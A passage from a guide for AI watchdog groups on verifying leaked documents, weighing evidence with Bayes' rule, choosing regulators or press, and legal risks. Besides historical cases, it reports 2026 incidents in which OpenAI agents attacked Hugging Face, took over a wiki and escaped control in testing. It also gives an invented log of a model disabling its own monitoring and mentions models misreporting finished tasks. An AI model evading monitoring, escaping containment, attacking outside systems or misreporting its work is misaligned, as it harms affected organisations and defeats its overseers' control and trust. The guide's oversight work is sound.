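6. Write down what remains unknown, and publish that along with the finding.

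A watchdog group contacts the operator late in the verification process because the operator may start looking for the source as soon as it hears the questions. The operator's reply is often the best test of whether a document is complete, since it has the rest of the file and good reason to produce any page that helps its case. Before contacting the operator, the group can look for missing page numbers, attachments and replies, and ask the source what they left out.

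### A forged report on food delivery

In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, who claimed to be a software engineer, wrote that a food-delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld the best-paid orders from the most desperate. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user, who sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical report marked "Confidential", full of charts and formulas. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the report convinced him at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

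Several ordinary checks exposed the hoax. Newton asked the user for current or former colleagues who could help him understand the report, but the user offered none. Google's Gemini model detected a hidden watermark in the badge photo, which meant that Google's AI had made or edited most of it. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the report and found various mistakes. He explained that real companies write narrow papers about single experiments and do not put plans to exploit drivers and evade regulators in writing. It was also suspicious that the report supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including some that had nothing to do with the score.

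The watermark test works only on images from Google's own tools, so finding no watermark would have proved little. The company's denial was also weak evidence. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who thought such a score was acceptable (Fortune, 2026), but he would probably have said so whether or not the post was true. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reports that the user had given similar evidence to another news site, The Verge. If both outlets had published, readers would have seen two confirmations from the same forger.

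Newton writes that such a report would once have seemed credible largely because nobody would spend so long on a prank. An AI tool can now produce one in minutes. A log from an AI developer is probably even easier to forge, because it is mostly plain text and a model can generate thousands of lines in a consistent format. Forgers can also copy the style of real agent records that researchers have published.

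### The anonymous callers and David Graham

False evidence can also come from people who work where they say they do. In the autumn of 2004 David Graham, an associate director in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, asked the Government Accountability Project (GAP) for advice. His supervisors opposed publishing his study on the heart risks of the painkiller Vioxx. A few weeks later, people presenting themselves as anonymous whistleblowers began calling GAP. They said that Graham's research was unreliable and might involve scientific misconduct, and that he was a bully.

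Thomas Devine, the lawyer who had taken Applegate's case at Zimmer, was by then GAP's legal director, and he took the callers seriously at first. By his account in a *Washington Post* story, reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Seeks Review by Government Watchdog* (2004), he persuaded the callers to send documents supporting their charges and then challenged Graham on those documents. Graham had reasonable explanations. Devine asked the callers for more information, but they supplied none.

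He also worked out who they were, because their phone numbers and the details of their arguments pointed to managers at the FDA. According to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, he tested this by addressing them by name, and they did not deny it. GAP took Graham on as a client that November.

The callers were managers, which suggested a motive, but their criticism of the study could still have been right. The exchange of documents was better evidence, because both sides had a fair chance to support their accounts and only Graham could. There was also evidence from outside the dispute. Merck, the manufacturer, had withdrawn Vioxx in September after a long-term trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

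Almost all of this account comes from Devine, who by then was representing Graham. He would not name the callers, because they had first approached GAP as whistleblowers and its rules protected them, so outsiders could not check his identification of them. The FDA acknowledged only that an employee had contacted GAP, and said it had not known beforehand. Later evidence favours Graham. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, one of his directors made unfounded allegations of misconduct to the editor of *The Lancet*. Graham's study was eventually published.

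### The Heartland papers

In February 2012 somebody using the name "Heartland insider" e-mailed six documents to 15 journalists and bloggers. The documents appeared to come from the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. Most attention went to budget and fundraising papers for a board meeting and to a memo headed "2012 Heartland Climate Strategy". The memo was the most quotable, and it was the only document that mentioned keeping scientists with mainstream views out of outlets such as *Forbes*. The Heartland Institute called the memo "a total fake" and said it had not yet confirmed whether the other papers were authentic.

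The Associated Press therefore checked the papers without Heartland's help. Borenstein (2012) reported in *Leaks show group's climate efforts* that a consultant designing a school curriculum, a former television weatherman, a Chicago official and two corporate donors had each confirmed the passages about themselves. They were good second sources because they knew about their own dealings with Heartland without relying on the leak. Borenstein also told readers which parts nobody had confirmed, including a plan to support Wisconsin Republicans under the name "Operation Angry Badger".

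Even an accurate entry could mislead readers about a donor's views on climate. The papers showed that Microsoft had given Heartland $69,000 over three years, but Microsoft said it donated software to 44,000 nonprofits, so the gift was poor evidence that it shared Heartland's views. The Charles Koch Foundation's $25,000 was for healthcare research, according to a statement quoted by DeSmog, the climate website that first put the papers online.

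Checks on the memo raised more doubts. Discover's *Tales From the Heartland* quoted a writer who had compared the memo's metadata with the other files' and found it suspicious. The memo also stated that the Koch foundation had given $200,000 in 2011, but *Heartland leak*, a Carbon Brief article, points out that the fundraising plan listed $25,000 for that year and a hoped-for increase of $200,000 for the next. A forger who misread the plan could have made that mistake, but so could a careless employee.

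On 20 February Peter Gleick, a water scientist who headed the Pacific Institute in California, admitted that he had sent the documents. Gleick wrote that he had received the memo anonymously in the post early that year. To check it, he had written to Heartland under someone else's name, and Heartland had sent him the board papers. He then forwarded the memo and the board papers together, so the recipients could not tell that the memo came from a different, unknown source.

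Gleick said the board papers confirmed many of the facts in the memo. DeSmog's *Evaluation shows "Faked" Heartland Climate Strategy Memo is Authentic* (2012) made a similar argument, citing the overlap between the two. But Heartland said, in a statement quoted by KQED, that a forger had pasted text from the board papers into the memo and added commentary. If so, the overlap was unavoidable and is not evidence that the memo is authentic. The overlap would be much stronger evidence if the memo existed before Gleick had the board papers, because its writer must then have learned Heartland's plans some other way. Only Gleick's word supported that order of events. He could have proved it by leaving a dated copy of the memo with a lawyer before he contacted Heartland.

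The Pacific Institute (2012) reinstated him in June and said an independent review had supported his account. Climate Central reported that the institute refused to release the review. The institute had also declined for months to name the investigators. Nobody has publicly established who wrote the memo.

Carbon Brief opened *Undermining the IPCC, keeping opposing voices out, dissuading the teaching of science* (Hunt, 2012) with three quotations from the memo and later retracted the quotations. Gleick resigned as chair of an American Geophysical Union task force on scientific ethics, according to Physics Today's *Climate document leak leads to scientist's resignation* (2012). His deception gave Heartland a grievance of its own, and Hunt (2012), in *Peter Gleick reveals himself as source of Heartland documents*, expected the dispute to draw attention away from what the papers revealed. Leaving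 out the memo would have lost little, since nearly everything the Associated Press confirmed was in the board papers.

### How much each check is worth

A check is useful if a genuine document and a forged one would be likely to give different results. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, puts a number on this:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the document is genuine ÷ chance of this result if it is forged)*

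In this invented example, a group receives an incident log that seems to show an AI model switching off its own monitoring. The group initially gives even odds (1 to 1) that the log is genuine.

| Check and result | Chance if genuine | Chance if forged | Multiply odds by | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source proves she works at the company and explains how she got the log | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 1 |
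| Times, names and formats are consistent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 |
| A former contractor who has never seen the log describes the same event | 50% | 5% | 10 | 60 to 1 |
| An outside engineer finds nothing wrong with it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 180 to 1 |
| The company calls it a fake but gives no details | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 120 to 1 |

Odds of 120 to 1 mean a probability of about 99 percent.

Now suppose the contractor knows about the event only because a friend sent him the same log. He would describe its contents whether or not it was real. The chance of his account matching might be 95 percent if the log is genuine and 90 percent if it is forged, because he might have noticed a fake. His account then multiplies the odds that the log is genuine by about 1.06 instead of 10. The final odds are less than 13 to 1, and the chance that the log is a forgery rises from 1 in 121 to about 1 in 14.

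The percentages are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the result of one check doesn't predict the result of another. That is doubtful here, because a forger who gets the formats right is also more likely to fool the engineer. A cautious group would count those two checks as little more than one. The result also depends on the starting odds. If nine in ten unsolicited logs are fakes, which is possible now that logs are so easy to forge, the group should start at odds of 1 to 9 that a log is real, and the same five checks raise the odds only to about 13 to 1.

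### The oil on the Brent Spar

None of these odds help the group interpret the log. In 1995, Greenpeace drew the wrong conclusion from a genuine oil sample. Shell had permission to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage buoy, in deep water in the north-east Atlantic. Activists occupying the buoy lowered containers down the vent pipes that led to its tanks. They concluded that oil filled the top 60 feet of the 300-foot tanks, and Greenpeace estimated that 5,500 tonnes remained on board, while Shell estimated 53 tonnes.

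When Greenpeace activists sampled the Brent Spar's tanks, a container may have filled with oil left in the pipe before it reached the tank. In *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology*, Schoon (1995) reports that Greenpeace UK's head of science admitted the group had not allowed for the length of the pipes. Sludge had also blocked the pipes to two other tanks, so the activists could not compare results. They could have checked whether a container had reached the tank by comparing the length of line they let out with the length of the pipe. The engineers who tested Volkswagen's diesels could check their results against those from a BMW and from laboratory tests.

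The error grew as Greenpeace repeated the result. Peter Melchett, its UK director, wrote in his letter of apology that the group had often stressed that its sampling was not definitive. But on 19 June he had told Shell's board that the sampling showed a particular quantity of oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) quotes the letter. Shell dropped its plan that month, during a European petrol boycott.

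Greenpeace discovered the mistake while corresponding with Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian certification body that Shell had hired to examine the buoy. It apologised in early September, before DNV had finished. In October DNV put the oil at 74 to 103 tonnes, according to The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*. Greenpeace's figure was more than 50 times too high. Shell's oil estimate was much closer, though too low, but it may have badly underestimated the PCBs, a group of toxic and long-lasting chemicals. Shell had estimated less than 20 grams, while DNV thought there could be up to eight kilograms. When contractors later dismantled the buoy, they found 150 tons of oil, according to Marine Link, which was more than DNV had estimated.

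DNV also investigated a witness who had sworn, in an affidavit that Greenpeace supported, that three barrels of toxic waste had been hidden on the buoy for 15 years. Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995) reports that he changed his story over two interviews and that an inspection of the tanks found no such waste.

Greenpeace could have made its case without either claim. Huxham and Sumner (1999), in *Emotion, Science and Rationality*, found that Greenpeace was right to complain that nobody had made a full independent inventory before Shell decided to sink the buoy. Greenpeace's main concern was the precedent for dumping other structures at sea, and that concern did not depend on how much oil this one held. But the false figure allowed the energy minister, Tim Eggar, to call the whole campaign "completely misleading".

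### Tests that look like incidents

Like the oil sample, an AI log can be misleading if the reader doesn't know where it came from. Developers deliberately test models in situations where they might deceive, sabotage or escape. A log may show a model copying itself to an outside server when the server was simulated. SB 53 excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, so the same log could record either an incident the company had to report or routine research.

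If the group in the invented example is 99 percent sure that its log is genuine but thinks it equally likely to come from a test, the chance that it records a real incident is only about 50 percent. More checks on the file's metadata won't improve that much. The group needs evidence about the setting:

- the run's configuration, which may name a test or list simulated tools,
- messages showing whether staff were surprised and stopped the run, and
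- effects outside the company, such as an intrusion that another firm recorded.

The last of these is the most convincing because a simulated server leaves no trace on anyone else's network. It also guards against accepting "it was only a test" too easily. OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face began in a hacking test but went beyond it, so a group should ask the developer both whether there was a test and whether the effects stayed inside it.

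A model's account of itself is weaker evidence. It may report a task as finished when it wasn't, or name the wrong developer, as probably happened with some agents on Tencent's platform. The visitor logs were therefore better evidence than the agents' names for linking the wiki edits to OpenAI.

Few people can read these logs well, and most of them work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on one for access. A former employee may owe the company confidentiality, and an engineer at a competitor may be too quick to find fault. The group can ask two readers with different interests, show each only the passages they need, and report any disagreement. It helps if one of them knows how the company works. Newton's engineer recognised the food-delivery report as a fake partly because he knew what companies do and don't write down.

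### Checking what an AI tool has sorted

A lawsuit or a large leak can produce more transcripts than a small group could read in years, so groups increasingly use AI models to sort them. Even the outside investigators at OpenAI, who had full transcripts, relied on automatic sorting for some of their counts. These tools flag some harmless transcripts and miss some important ones, so somebody has to read random samples by hand to estimate how often each error happens.

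Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 transcripts and flags 2,000 as attempts to get around a safeguard. A researcher reads 200 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and agrees with the tool on 150, so about 1,500 of the 2,000 are likely to be real attempts. She then reads 300 of the 98,000 transcripts the tool didn't flag and finds three more attempts. That is 1 percent, which suggests that the tool missed about 980. A group that reported 2,000 attempts would be counting about 500 false alarms and leaving out about 980 real attempts. The likely total is nearly 2,500.

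The second estimate is rough. With only three finds in 300 checks, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,800. Even if the checks had found none, the tool could still have missed some. As a rule of thumb, after *n* random checks with no finds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 checks that is 1 percent, or 980 transcripts.

If the group publishes a total, it should give the range and explain how it drew the samples. Before it publishes a particular incident, a person has to read the whole transcript, because a tool's summary can omit the line showing that the server was simulated. Sampling also can't reveal records missing from the collection, like the set Anthropic overlooked in its July search. To find those, the group has to look for gaps in run numbers and dates, and ask the developer what belongs there.

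## Publishing and getting someone to act

A group that has checked its evidence has to decide who should see it first, how much to show them and how long to wait. Publicity can make a regulator act on a problem it has ignored, but it can also warn the operator, expose the source or show an attacker what to try.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 a former security manager at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards there were sleeping on duty. The guards worked for Wackenhut, a contractor to the plant's owner, Exelon. The NRC passed the complaint to Exelon and asked it to investigate. Exelon replied that it had found no evidence, and in August the NRC closed the case.

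Kerry Beal, one of the guards, had complained to his supervisors without result. He filmed his colleagues in the "ready room", where armed guards wait between patrols to respond to an attack. Several had their eyes closed or were slumped over tables. The video reached WCBS, a New York television station, which told the NRC about it in September.

Within about two weeks the NRC sent a special inspection team. The team confirmed that guards had been inattentive on several occasions, but did not think this had seriously weakened the plant's overall security. Exelon dropped Wackenhut and took over security itself at all ten of its nuclear plants. In December the NRC asked every American nuclear operator to explain how it kept its guards alert, and in January 2009 it proposed a $65,000 fine for Exelon.

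The letter described the same conduct that the video showed. But the NRC had left Exelon to check the letter's claims, and Exelon could deny them, while nobody could watch the video and report that the guards were awake. The NRC also knew that a television station had the video, so we can't separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of publicity in this case.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) mainly provided background for the Peach Bottom case. In 2002 it published *Nuclear Power Plant Security: Voices from Inside the Fences*, based on interviews with guards at 13 sites, many of whom thought their forces were too small and too poorly trained to stop an attack. That may have made reporters and congressional staff more willing to believe a guard five years later. But Beal is usually credited with the video and WCBS with publishing it, so calling Peach Bottom a POGO exposure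 would be an exaggeration.

### Regulator first or press first

The letter to the NRC was worth sending even though it failed. Once the video came out, the letter showed that the NRC had known of the allegation for six months, and the agency had to review both Exelon's guards and its own handling of complaints.

A regulator can demand files before the operator knows which ones matter, and may be able to stop the work. In the United States, an employee who reports to an authority is much more likely to have legal protection than one who goes to a newspaper. But a regulator may forward the complaint to the company, take years over it, or refuse to say whether it is investigating.

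Going to the press first makes sense if the regulator has already ignored the problem, is implicated in it or has no power over it, or if people need the information to protect themselves. It is a poor choice if the operator still holds the evidence and could easily delete it. It can also damage a later prosecution, because witnesses who have read one another's accounts are less convincing.

A group can often complain to the regulator first and publish later. It sends a dated complaint, asks the regulator not to pass on anything that could identify the source, and says when it intends to publish. It then publishes the finding along with what the regulator did, if anything. Three months is a reasonable default wait, since European law generally gives an authority that long before a whistleblower may go public. If somebody could be hurt within a week, the group should wait a few days at most.

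The choice of authority matters too. In California, for example, the attorney general can sue a developer and the Office of Emergency Services can't.

### How much difference publicity makes

The best evidence comes from an experiment on polluters. China requires its largest industrial polluters to measure their emissions continuously and publish the readings, so anyone can see when a plant exceeds its limits. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, published in the *American Economic Review*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) followed about 25,000 plants and randomly decided how volunteers would respond to violations. For some plants, the volunteers complained privately to the firm or the local regulator. For others, they posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where anyone, including the regulator, could see it. The volunteers made no complaints about plants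 in a control group.

Public complaints reduced later violations by 62 percent compared with the control group, and sulphur dioxide emissions by about 12 percent. Emissions probably fell less because plants produce most of their pollution while within the limits. Private complaints led to smaller improvements.

The regulators could already see the pollution readings, but the Weibo posts let other people see the complaints and notice if nobody answered them. To test whether this mattered, the researchers added likes and shares to some posts at random. Regulators were about 40 percent more likely to reply to those posts and 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. The researchers also varied the proportion of plants that received complaints from city to city, and found no sign that improvements at those plants came at the expense of the others.

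These results apply best where a regulator has a numerical limit, a trustworthy reading and the power to punish, but hasn't used that power. Chinese local officials also answered to superiors who were pressing them to cut pollution, and a popular post might have reached those superiors. Most AI incidents meet none of these conditions. No public meter measures a model's behaviour, and a watchdog group may have to persuade the authority that a violation happened. The experiment is still a good reason to publish a complaint that a regulator has quietly set aside.

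Publicity can also affect companies that nobody has accused. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about workplaces that received large penalties, generally above $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The violations in the two groups were about equally bad, so any difference probably came from the press releases.

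After a press release, OSHA found 73 percent fewer violations when it inspected other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers worried about how their own workers would react, for example by demanding changes or leaving.

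A watchdog group shouldn't expect its press release to have the effect of 210 inspections, as OSHA's did. OSHA was announcing penalties it had already imposed, so readers had little reason to doubt it, while a watchdog group usually publishes an allegation that the company disputes. The effect Johnson found also came from many small employers learning that the same thing could happen to them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they already watch one another closely. However, employees at AI companies resemble the workers in Johnson's explanation, since they are hard to replace and many care about safety.

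### Documents, outlets and notice to the operator

Publishing the full documents lets readers check the group's interpretation and find things it missed. This works well for material that was already public, as it did for the agents' posts on the German wiki. It is riskier for insider documents, because a full set may contain private information or reveal who had access to it. A summary with short quotations is safer, but readers must trust the group's selection. As a compromise, the group can show the full set to a court, a regulator or an independent expert, and publish only the pages that prove the point.

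If a watchdog group gives one news outlet an exclusive, the outlet's reporters will spend weeks on complicated papers because they know a competitor won't publish first. The outlet's lawyers will also check the story. But the outlet then decides when to publish and what to leave out, and it may lose interest.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, used both methods in 2021. She filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began a series on them in September. A few weeks later, other news organisations received copies that her lawyers had redacted for Congress. The *Journal* had time to understand the material, and the others could then look for what it had missed. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the series began.

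An exclusive suits a large or technical set of documents that needs explaining. Open release suits evidence that many people can test, or a danger that many people need to know about at once. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents combined the two by publishing their report and data on 4 September, the same day as the Reuters story.

The operator needs enough notice to correct mistakes. Two or three days is usually enough for a claim that rests on two public documents, such as a missing section in a system card. A claim that depends on thousands of log entries may need a week or more. Longer notice gives the operator more time to look for the source or to announce its own version before the group publishes. A fixed deadline limits both risks, and the group should say in the published piece how long the operator had to respond.

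Security flaws need different treatment because publishing them can help attackers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows only seven days, because secrecy no longer protects anyone. A watchdog group could use the same deadlines when it finds an unrepaired flaw at an AI developer.

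### What to withhold

Readers need enough detail to judge whether a lapse happened, which is usually much less than they would need to repeat it.

| Detail | Why withhold it | What the group can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| A working method for exploiting an unrepaired flaw | Other people could use it | The kind of flaw and the date the group reported it, with the method later |
| Passwords and access keys | They may still work | The fact that the company exposed them, and for how long |
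| A model's answers in a test on biological weapons | They could help somebody make one | The danger level the test measured and whether the model reached it |
| File formatting, access times and distribution lists | The operator could trace the source | A quotation or paraphrase that the source has approved |

Protecting a source can conflict with proving the case. If a company had 15 days to report an incident, the group needs the date staff discovered it to prove the company missed the deadline. It can't replace that date with "early spring", even if the exact date could identify the source. The group can look for the same date in a record that many more people have seen. If it finds none, the source has to decide whether publishing the finding is worth the risk.

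Operators sometimes call a document dangerous because it is embarrassing. An outside security or biology expert can tell the watchdog group which sentences would help an attacker. If the group removes those sentences, it should say what kind of material they contained, as it would expect a developer to do.

### What followed the AI disclosures of 2026

Two disclosures started most of the official activity around AI safety lapses that autumn. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Only the second disclosure came from a watchdog, when the independent researchers and Reuters made the wiki incident public on 4 September.

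| Response | What it followed | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new containment measures, 26 August | Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's own investigation | Announced nine days before the wiki report |
| OpenAI's rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, 16 September | The wiki report | Published, but voluntary |
| OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, by 26 September | A review that began after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI expected the review to take months |
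| California attorney general's investigation and subpoena, September | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | The state sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, confirmed 30 September | Unclear | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported 15 October |
| Questions from members of Congress | The Hugging Face attack, then the wiki report | OpenAI refused to answer the first set; any hearings under a new majority must wait until January 2027 |

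#### OpenAI's own rules

In its August account, OpenAI promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning. It attributed the changes to the July attack and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI announced these measures before the wiki researchers published, so the researchers can't take credit for them.

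Watchdogs tried to influence OpenAI in July. In its Preparedness Framework, the company says it will halt development of a model that reaches "critical" cyber capability until it has suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of Encode said the model behind the attack seemed to qualify (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI did not directly say whether it did. Johnston also noted that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that nobody outside the company could tell whether the flaws in this attack met it, which made the watchdogs' case harder to prove. OpenAI later reported that it had locked away the main model involved and delayed some training runs, but it described these steps as part of its response to the attack.

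OpenAI's promised disclosure rules are the clearest result of a watchdog's work. The day after the wiki report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode and promised a framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that a standard already existed, because OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

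Twelve days after the wiki report, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. OpenAI still chooses which incidents to publish, and it can change the framework. Johnston told Nolan that a law covering such incidents would last longer than a voluntary promise.

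It is harder to tell whether the wiki report prompted OpenAI to inform European officials. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The EU AI Act allows 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe. If OpenAI reported it before 4 September, officials learned of it through the law's reporting requirement without any help from the researchers, although the public still knew nothing. If OpenAI reported it afterwards, publication may well have prompted it to do so.

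#### Notices to affected organisations

OpenAI's notices came from a search of about 50 petabytes of data, which the company began after the Hugging Face attack, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The total of more than 100 covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Nolan reported that one notice concerned a second incident involving the Australian government.

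OpenAI started with cases in which its models may have got past another organisation's security, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a website. It also counted posts that its agents left on other people's sites, which it called "agent spam", according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The wiki researchers had exposed this behaviour, so their report may have widened a search that was already under way. OpenAI published only anonymised summaries, so outsiders can't match them to particular websites unless the recipients of its notices speak publicly.

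#### California's lawsuit

California's investigation began in September after the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, also describes it as a formal investigation of that attack. The wiki report came out the same month and may have added urgency, but the central event was the attack, which the victim had discovered.

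Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it of having "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and other developers four days earlier, but the state had been investigating since September, so it is unlikely to have copied them.

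The state's case is narrower than the nonprofits' and draws on the results of an official investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published six incident reports in September. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that outsiders can see only a small part of the total.

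Even with a subpoena, the state got less than it wanted. The complaint says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's August account says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that its staff made the connection the next day. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alarm, so the dispute may depend partly on what counts as learning of the loss of control. Internal messages from that week would help settle it.

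The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, and doesn't mention SB 53. Unfair competition penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size unless a court counts many violations. The request for an injunction matters more, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The claims were still unproven on 5 December, and OpenAI had until at least 16 December to respond in court.

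The complaint also mentions attacks that "OpenAI and third parties have identified" since July. So although outside researchers didn't start the investigation, they probably helped the state argue that Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

#### The FTC and Congress

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions that agents from several companies had hacked outside websites, but the FTC didn't say what had prompted it to act. The *New York Post*, which first reported the investigation, said it had been going on for months. If so, it may have begun before the wiki report. The FTC's most recent public step was to issue subpoenas, which *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) links to possible harm to consumers.

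A watchdog's findings made an unanswered question from Congress more useful. After the July attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The letter had no legal force, but it put the refusal on record. When the wiki report appeared, Ryan could point to a case that OpenAI had not told them about, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November.

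### Where action followed

Regulators acted most firmly when a group could show that an operator had broken a specific rule, such as a reporting duty (Texas A&M and DuPont) or an emission limit (Volkswagen). The authority could then find a violation without deciding how dangerous the germ, the chemical or the exhaust was. Johnston's argument in July depended instead on the meaning of "all severity levels", and OpenAI could decline to discuss it.

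The authority also had to be able to stop something the operator cared about. Federal officials suspended research at Texas A&M, the NRC halted construction at Zimmer, and American regulators withheld approval from Volkswagen's new diesels. DuPont's case ended in a penalty instead. No AI watchdog's complaint has yet led an American authority to stop a developer's work. The injunction California is seeking would come closest, but the state's case began with a victim's announcement.

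Evidence that others could check made it harder to close a case quietly. The Peach Bottom video, the exhaust readings from Volkswagen cars and the posts on the German wiki let people outside the group see what had happened. Somebody also had to keep going after being ignored or turned down. Beal started filming at Peach Bottom after his supervisors ignored him, and Thomas Applegate kept pressing his case against Zimmer after the first investigation rejected it.

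These cases are well known mostly because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a group had all of these advantages and still failed. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers has most of these advantages, yet no authority has publicly ruled on it. Action also doesn't prove that a group was right. Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar while Greenpeace was still publicising its mistaken estimate of the oil on board.

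## Legal pressure on the groups themselves

Companies and governments sometimes respond to a watchdog group's work by taking the group to court or drawing it into someone else's case. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, uses the cost and burden of a lawsuit to silence a critic, so the company that brings it doesn't have to win. Not every lawsuit against a watchdog group is a SLAPP, since groups sometimes publish false claims or break the law to get evidence.

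### What triggers each risk

| Risk | What triggers it | What the outcome usually depends on (US law) |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for messages or donor lists | A lawsuit in which one side thinks the group has relevant evidence, even if nobody accuses the group of anything | Relevance, the burden of complying, and whether it would expose supporters or sources |
| Defamation claim | A false statement of fact that damages a reputation | A company that counts as a public figure must prove that the group knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it |
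| Trade-secret claim | Obtaining or publishing a secret that the group knows, or should know, somebody disclosed improperly | Whether the information was really secret, and how much it matters to the public |
| Contempt of court | Breaking a protective order, or knowingly helping somebody else break it | The wording of the order and what the group knew about it |
| Computer-access charge or claim | Entering a computer or account without permission | Whether the material was open to anyone |
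| Secrecy or espionage charge | Obtaining or passing on information that a government protects | What the information was, and what the group knew and intended |

A group can largely avoid the computer-access risk by staying out of systems that are closed to it. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki read pages and logs that anyone could open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main American computer-crime law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they were entitled to see. A group that logs in with an employee's password therefore takes a much greater legal risk than one that receives a file the employee had permission to open.

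Secrecy law is less predictable. The American Espionage Act has no exception for nonprofits or publishers. In 2005 prosecutors charged two employees of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, with conspiring to obtain and pass on defence secrets. They did not drop the case until 2009.

### Publishing what somebody else took

In 1993 an unknown person recorded a mobile-phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off school-board members' front porches. Jack Yocum, who led a taxpayers' group that opposed the union, found the tape in his mailbox and passed it to a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who broadcast it. The officials sued under wiretapping laws. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected both men, because they had played no part in the illegal recording, obtained the tape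 lawfully, and disclosed something of public concern. The court treated Yocum the same as the broadcasters, so the ruling also helps groups that are not news organisations.

A group loses this protection if it takes part in the wrongdoing. Peter Gleick, who got Heartland's board papers by writing under another person's name, would have had trouble claiming it. Asking for material is less risky than helping to take it. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic Party's lawsuit against WikiLeaks over stolen e-mails, ruling that a publisher may even request stolen documents if it does not take part in the theft. Other courts do not have to follow that decision.

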